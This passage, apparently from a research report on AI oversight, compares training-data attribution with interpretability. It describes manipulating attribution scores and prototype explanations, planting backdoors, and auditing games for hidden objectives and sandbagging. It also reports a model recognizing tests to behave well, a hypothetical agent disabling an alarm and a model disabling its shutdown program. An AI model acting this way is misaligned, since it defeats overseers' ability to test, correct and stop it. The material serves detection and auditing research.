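Even a removal test can reward the wrong thing. A memorization score compares how often models classify an example correctly when it is in the training data and when it is not:

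memorization = P(correct | trained with it) − P(correct | trained without it)

If models get a strange image right 95 percent of the time after training on it and 20 percent of the time otherwise, its memorization score is 0.75. The models may still learn nothing from it about any other image. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi found in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) that sellers could raise estimates of this score by changing only their own images, without knowing exactly how the buyer calculates it. They argue from a theorem that an accurate model remains open to such manipulation unless its training strictly limits the effect of any one example.

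*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) examines joint training, in which participants such as hospitals keep their data and send only updates to a shared model. In the paper's test, one of ten participants added generated images of the classes missing from its own data. Its share of the credit rose from 5.5 to 16.8 percent, and its rank rose from last to second. Across nine combinations of data and network, it always rose from last to between second and seventh. Credit also shifted toward it under leave-one-out scoring, which leaves out one participant at a time.

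The participant may have deserved some of this credit. The shared model's accuracy rose in three of the nine combinations, presumably because the generated images filled real gaps. But accuracy fell in the other six, by up to 4.4 points, and the participant still moved up the ranking. A hospital group that used these scores to decide whose data to trust could end up relying on generated images.

The conflict experiments suggest that someone could often change a retrieval system's answer by planting a false document and getting the search to fetch it. The citation would still be faithful, because the planted document did cause the answer.

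### Someone who can change only the input

A patient or applicant usually can't change the model or the case base, but may be able to alter the image they submit. Hoffmann and colleagues altered an image this way, adding crafted noise that made the model match a head prototype to a bird's stomach. They consider such mismatches more dangerous in medicine, where people are less able to notice them than they are with birds.

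Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, had found something similar in an earlier prototype network for handwritten digits. Before the change, a picture of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterward the closest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94. The network still labeled the picture a 2, which was possible because its output depends on the distances to all 15 prototypes. Someone shown only the closest prototype would have been misled, but could still have checked the calculation if shown all of it.

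Zheng and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. That is about ten times the limit in the bird experiment and probably visible. Both teams also used the network's weights to find the changes, so an applicant without access to them would find this harder. Such an attack would most likely lead an overseer to reject a correct decision because the reason looks wrong. If a dishonest developer has planted a backdoor, a person who can alter the input could also add the pattern that triggers it.

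### Which defenses work

The vote margin gives a measured guarantee against altered stored data. Other measured defenses are weaker. Training ProtoPNet to resist crafted noise made its matches harder to move but lowered its accuracy by about 20 points. Gao and colleagues tested a standard filter that rejects unusual updates, and it flagged the cheating participant in at most 2 percent of rounds, compared with 10 percent for picking one of the ten participants at random. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) derives certified intervals for gradient-based attribution scores, which limit how far a score can move when the data change by a set amount. An overseer could treat two examples as tied if their intervals overlap. The intervals only cover changes in the data, so they don't protect against a developer who manipulates the model.

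Most of the procedures a regulator could require are untested. None of these attack studies tried a logged case base or records of where each example came from, so the argument for both rests on reasoning about the attacks.

A hospital could keep a fixed case base and log every change. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the case base, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single photograph. An auditor could then detect later tampering, but not a bad photograph that was there from the start. The hospital would need a separate hash for the model, because the choice of neighbors also depends on the model's embedding.

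Provenance records would show who supplied each example, when, and with what equipment. They could reveal that a prototype came from a picture outside the training data, as in the bird models. They are more useful when combined with the vote margin. If a decision can withstand 399 changed examples and no clinic supplied more than 300, no single clinic could have decided it, provided the embedding came from elsewhere. Provenance records would not expose the faint alterations that Wang and colleagues tested, but they would identify the supplier once someone found the alterations.

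In independent recomputation, someone other than the developer runs the model again. For kNN, this can establish whether the displayed neighbors voted, as long as the software breaks ties the same way each time. Jia and colleagues suggest using hashes for this too. But recomputation would reproduce the car prototypes, the backdoored diagnosis and the manipulated influence scores, because in each case the developer had changed the model itself.

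An auditor would have to check the training to catch such changes. Yadav and colleagues suggest that developers provide cryptographic proofs that they carried out the stated training, which can be done without revealing the data. They also suggest checking whether the model is at a low point of its loss, as the influence formula assumes. They didn't measure how well either defense works. The second would suit logistic regression better than deep networks, because honest developers often stop training deep networks before they reach that point.

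If a regulator named the attribution method in advance, a developer could not try several and report the best result. The regulator would also have to fix the method's settings, because they can change the ranking too. But a developer who knows the method can train a model to suit it. Yadav and colleagues found that their manipulation worked less well for the very top ranks when the scores came from test cases the developer had not seen. A regulator could therefore announce the method early and choose the test cases only after the developer has handed over the model.

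Removal tests are the most direct check, but the result depends on what the overseer removes. Removing the headlight prototype would lower the auklet's score and seem to confirm the explanation. For the skin lesion, removing a displayed prototype would also miss the cause. Covering everything outside the highlighted boxes would hide the pattern in the corner, and the diagnosis would probably change back. Baniecki and Biecek didn't try this, but Sacha and colleagues used the same idea to test pixels outside the box. For influence scores, an independent party could retrain the model with and without the disputed photograph. That would also show whether honest training produces anything like the model the developer supplied.

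## How do examples compare with mechanistic interpretability?

Retraining a classifier without a disputed training photograph can show that the photograph mattered, but not what the classifier learned from it. Suppose a dermatologist's classifier gives a malignancy score of 80 percent to a harmless mole marked with surgical ink. Training-data attribution might trace the score to 200 photographs of melanomas, all marked with ink, while mechanistic interpretability might find a feature in the classifier that responds to ink and raises the score.

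Examples help people trace where a decision came from, while internal analysis helps them understand how the network computed it. Someone who sees only the photographs has to notice the ink among everything else they share. If they see only the feature, they know what went wrong in the computation, but not which clinic's photographs the network learned it from.

### Removing data and changing internal activity

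Researchers can test both kinds of explanation. To test an attribution, they retrain the network without the data in question. To test a claim about a feature, they change the feature's activity while the network processes the photograph. With invented scores, the results might be:

| Change | Malignancy score |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Retrain without the 200 inked melanomas | 35% |
| Keep the network and suppress the ink feature | 40% |

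Suppressing the feature takes one more run of the same network, which uses far less compute than retraining. It also tests the classifier the hospital uses, while retraining produces another one that may differ for random reasons.

An engineer who changes a model's internal activity may create a state that never occurs in normal use. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviors in language models. One tool added a concept direction for honesty to a model's activity, a technique called steering. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, so investigators followed false leads.

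Detecting a property in a network's activity, without changing that activity, is weaker evidence that the network uses the property. A linear probe might detect ink almost perfectly in a network that never uses ink for its diagnosis.

Redundancy can hide an internal cause, just as it can hide the effect of removing data. If two features respond to the ink, suppressing one may barely change the score.

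### Tracing a computation through a stand-in

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes one of the most detailed methods for following a language model's computation. Researchers train a more interpretable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate parts of the model that are hard to read, then substitute it for those parts. They trace how the resulting replacement model gets from a particular prompt to its output, and draw the steps as a graph of features that strengthen or weaken one another.

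A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison (2025) notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. A list of influential documents would not show this, because it does not describe the computation.

Rudin's objection to imitation models partly applies here. The graph describes the replacement model, so it can be wrong about the original wherever the two models behave differently. But the replacement keeps much of the original network, unlike a simple imitation of COMPAS. Researchers can also change the corresponding activity in the original model and check whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

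### Where simple methods did as well

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features, have a more mixed record. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding from a headline whether the article appeared on the front page. It compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with five standard methods, including kNN, applied directly to the language model's activity.

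For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from the standard methods alone and then with the sparse autoencoder probes added. Under ordinary conditions, they chose a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding the probes also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other.

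Readable features helped explain some failures. One probe was supposed to detect the phrase "living room", but its features included one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature made the probe work better on text in another language. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could provide many of the same insights, including evidence of faulty data.

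Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task closer to oversight. They tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised by tricks that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A probe that used a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

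The team also ran a linear probe on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity. It did worse than a probe on the original activity, which suggests the autoencoder discarded information about harmful intent. An overseer who read only the features could therefore miss something the network represented.

After these and other disappointing results, the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), it gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team argues that partial understanding has already proved useful, while near-complete understanding still seems far away. It also regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activity, because nobody knew how much accuracy a practical task required. The team concedes that its new approach may miss breakthroughs that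 more open-ended research would produce.

The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things that nobody knew to look for. For example, the autoencoders have helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they want to detect, the team recommends collecting labeled examples and training a probe.

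Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much a simple internal method can do. The model's rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to zero in existing tests, but researchers found that it often recognized the tests and behaved well to pass them. When they subtracted an internal direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this steering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue that researchers should measure their methods on concrete safety tasks.

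### Looking for a hidden goal

Auditing games compare methods on problems with a known answer. One group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game designed by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the objective.

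People cannot play again once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. The agents could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search its training data by meaning. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

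Interpretability tools and the search of training data were both key to winning the game, which is the most direct evidence that the two approaches complement each other. The agent needed the search only for ideas it could test by talking to the model, not for proof that any document had caused the behavior. In one investigation, interpretability tools suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by checking the model's responses. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they may succeed less often on other models.

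AuditBench provides a broader test. It has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

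| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| A helper model writes texts for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| A helper model gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2 |
| A helper model writes the beginnings of the model's answers | 51.6 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. They may work partly because they bring out traces of its training examples. Having the model continue a text was especially effective with models trained on documents, succeeding in up to 87 percent of investigations. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the tool made it write a user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent learned what to test. An auditor may therefore learn something about the training data without access to it.

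Internal tools helped mainly with the easiest models. On average, five such tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, they lowered it by an average of almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though with them 8 of 16 investigations detected one model's bias against AI regulation, compared with 1 of 16 without them. With the tool in which a helper model writes the beginnings of answers, 15 of 16 detected it.

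Correct evidence from a model's internals did not always lead to a correct conclusion. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not include a search of training data, so AuditBench cannot show whether examples would have done better than internal tools. A more capable agent might also use the tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

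Investigators find it harder to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides its abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. After up to 160 hours of work, the team had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and labeled all three harmless models as sandbagging.

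Linear probes for deception correctly raised suspicion about one sandbagging model, but they also gave false alarms because the opposing team had trained models to have odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives. When the investigators were allowed to train the models, a single correct example of the test task restored a sandbagging model's full performance. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the final score was still only two out of five.

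Auditors do better when a model does not hide its behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to openly sabotage the company, and did not accuse either of two harmless models.

### Asking which data strengthened a concept

Researchers have also combined internal analysis with training data attribution. An ordinary influence function traces one response back to training examples. If that response recommends violent revenge and also mentions privacy law, examples about law may rank highly even though the overseer cares about the violence.

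Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the response with a concept. The calculation takes five steps:

1. Choose a concept, such as "evil", and find its direction v in one layer of the network, for example with a linear probe.
2. Ask the fine-tuned model some test questions and select the responses that show the trait most strongly.
3. For each of these responses x, measure how active the concept is. If a(x) is the layer's activity, this is c(x) = v · a(x), the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up.
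4. Compute the gradient of c(x), which shows how changing each weight would change the concept's activity.
5. Combine it with the inverse Hessian and the gradient of each training example z, as in an ordinary influence function.

The estimated effect of removing z from n training examples is then

change in concept activity ≈ (1/n) · ∇c(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the result is negative, the concept would have been less active without z, so training on z strengthened it. The formula differs from the ordinary one only in that c(x) replaces the loss on a test response.

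Two faster methods leave out the inverse Hessian and most of the gradient calculation. Projection Difference compares the training answer with the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning:

score(z) = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Vector Filter ignores the model's own answer and uses only v · a(training answer). If a training answer scores 5 on the "evil" direction and the model's own answer scores 4.8, Vector Filter gives the example a score of 5. Projection Difference subtracts the model's own score and gives the example 0.2, which reflects that training on it would teach the model little new.

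The researchers timed each method on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

At these speeds, influence functions would take about 13 days to process a million examples, and Vector Filter about 16 hours. Concept Influence itself saves no time. The times for the two slow methods exclude approximating the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

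### Finding the data behind emergent misalignment

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025.

The tests used four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half of the examples in each were harmless. In one harmful example, the answer suggests that a person with diabetes skip every third dose of insulin. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on these mixtures, ranked the training examples with each method, then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones and trained again. Another language model rated how evil or sycophantic the retrained models were.

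Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the bad behavior. Training only on the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. Qwen's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on all the insecure code data, and about 10 after training on only the selected examples. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets.

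The faster methods did well when the training examples resembled the behavior in the test. Vector Filter sometimes failed on the mathematical mistakes, which is understandable because incorrect arithmetic does not resemble evil behavior. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice. An overseer therefore cannot assume that the slowest method is always the most accurate.

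These results seem to conflict with those of Luo and colleagues and of Google DeepMind, who found that deleting selected examples often failed to change a model's behavior. The datasets probably explain much of the difference. Here the researchers had mixed clearly harmful examples with clean ones, so removing enough of the harmful half left little to teach the trait. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the remaining answers came from the same teacher and could still pass on the trait.

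The researchers also tried a real dataset, the OpenAssistant conversations, of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all of the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter, the method that takes the least compute, gave the best result on this dataset. Fine-tuning on the 5 percent it selected as safest matched the score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

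Sparse autoencoders can help summarize such rankings by grouping examples that activate the same feature. For a response about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups labeled as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence pointed to groups labeled as criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. These labels seem more relevant, but a developer who removed everything about historical oppression could delete accurate accounts of slavery, so people should read examples from a group before removing it.

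In an experiment on a language model with only 33 million parameters, researchers found training examples that had planted a backdoor, without knowing what triggered it. They compared the model's internal features before and after the backdoor training and looked for new ones. Ranking training examples by these new features separated the backdoor examples from normal ones with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The researchers had the original model and clean data for comparison, which an outside auditor may not have.

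### From an internal component to its training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) examines which training data created a particular component of a network. It studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Sarah Jones" appeared earlier in a text and the model now reads "Sarah", an induction head makes "Jones" more likely.

They first locate such a head by measuring how well it matches patterns. They then estimate how each training passage affects that ability, using only the weights in the head:

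influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f, calculated for the weights in the head

Here f measures how well the head performs its function. The most influential passages were often highly repetitive, such as XML code, LaTeX documents or repeated strings of a few meaningless letters. A person looking for the origin of a useful ability would probably have discarded some of them.

Chen and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining four small models of 14 to 160 million parameters. During the period when the heads normally form, they removed or duplicated the most influential passages, up to 10 percent of the total. The heads formed later when these passages were removed and sooner when they were duplicated, while the same changes to random passages had no such effect. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a long text rose and fell with the heads, which supports the theory that this ability depends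 on them.

However, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed or duplicated the passages. They still developed somewhat when the researchers excluded 95 percent of that period's passages from training. The influential passages therefore affected when the heads formed, but they formed because of the training data as a whole. This agrees with Dai and Gifford's finding that single examples matter less as datasets grow.

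An overseer who deletes the passages that seem to have created an unwanted component may only delay its formation. The method also counts only direct effects on the component, not changes to earlier parts of the network that feed into it. The researchers also applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model, but retraining that model would have cost too much, so they only inspected the passages the method selected.

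### What makes each approach expensive

Attribution takes more computation as the amount of training data grows. If each of the 11 billion passages in Steerling's index took as long as an example in the timing test, even Vector Filter would need roughly 20 years on the same hardware. A company can spread the work over many processors. It can also search only its fine-tuning data, but it would then miss causes in the rest of the training data. Retraining to confirm the result takes still more computation.

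Internal methods do not need the training data, so an auditor can use them on any model whose weights are available. Linear probes need so little compute that they can be run on every response. Sparse autoencoders and replacement models take a lot of compute to train, and people or other models then have to interpret thousands of features. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter their sparse autoencoder's output in several stages to make it short enough for an agent to use.

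### A refused loan with close precedents

Suppose a bank uses a kNN classifier with k = 5. The bank refuses an applicant because four of the five most similar past customers defaulted. It can show all five records with the names removed, and the applicant's adviser can recount the vote.

If the adviser proves that one of the four actually repaid, the vote becomes three to two and the bank still refuses. Proving it for two would reverse the decision. The adviser could also argue that the records leave out something important, such as the applicant's new job. Analyzing a model's internals does not give an applicant such specific facts to dispute.

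But the records do not show why the classifier treated these five customers as similar. A regulator with access to the network could train a probe for postal district, remove that direction from every customer's embedding and run the search again. If three of the new neighbors had repaid, the bank would have approved the loan, and the regulator would have evidence that the district affected the decision, even if the district did not appear in the displayed records.

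The bank can correct a false record immediately. To stop using the district, it has to change the embedding and repeat the regulator's test, because other information, such as rent, may still indicate where a customer lives.

If the bank used an ordinary classifier, similar customers would only be a post hoc explanation of the score. The regulator could still change the classifier's internal activity related to the district and see whether the score moved. Internal analysis is therefore more useful than precedents for an ordinary classifier, but less useful when the precedents' votes determine the score.

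### An agent's action with no close precedent

Suppose instead that a company leaves an AI agent running for a week to move its databases. On the fifth day an alarm keeps stopping one of the jobs, so the agent switches the alarm off without being told to and finishes the move.

A nearest-neighbor search always returns something. Here it might find a manual on silencing alarms, a forum post about failed jobs and a story about a disobedient robot. Each resembles part of what the agent did, but none explains why the agent combined those parts. If all the neighbors are far away, the company can at least see from the distances that the case is unusual. It won't see this if the network represents the action as routine maintenance, because the neighbors will then be close.

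Influence functions would have to start from a specific piece of the agent's output. They might trace the command that switched off the alarm to passages that taught the model how to write such commands. Concept Influence could be used to look for training data that strengthened a tendency to avoid oversight, but an engineer would first have to suspect that tendency and find a direction for it. A direction found in short conversations might not work after five days of activity.

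Engineers would do better to start with the agent's written reasoning and some simple experiments. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes a similar investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to solve a series of mathematics problems on a computer but had been told that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the task or obey the shutdown. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

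The company could restore the agent to the moment before it switched off the alarm, add an instruction that alarms take priority, and rerun it several times. It could also remove parts of the agent's history, such as a message about a deadline, to see which led to the action. ContextCite does much the same with retrieved passages. These tests treat the agent's inputs as possible causes and do not require a similar past case.

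If the agent still switches off the alarm, the company has more reason to look inside the model. A probe might show whether the agent represented the action as breaking a rule. Steering could reduce the agent's awareness of being tested, in case it behaves well only because it recognizes the experiment. Both methods can give false results, as the sandbagging game and the honesty steering showed, so engineers should check any explanation by using it to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. A full circuit graph is less practical because each graph covers one prompt, and the action may depend on thousands of earlier steps.

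Once the company understands the incident, it can store the record as a precedent, which is the last step in Aamodt and Plaza's cycle of case-based reasoning. A monitor could then compare other agents' actions with this precedent and alert a person when one is similar. That might catch another agent that switches off an alarm, but probably not one that avoids oversight in a different way.
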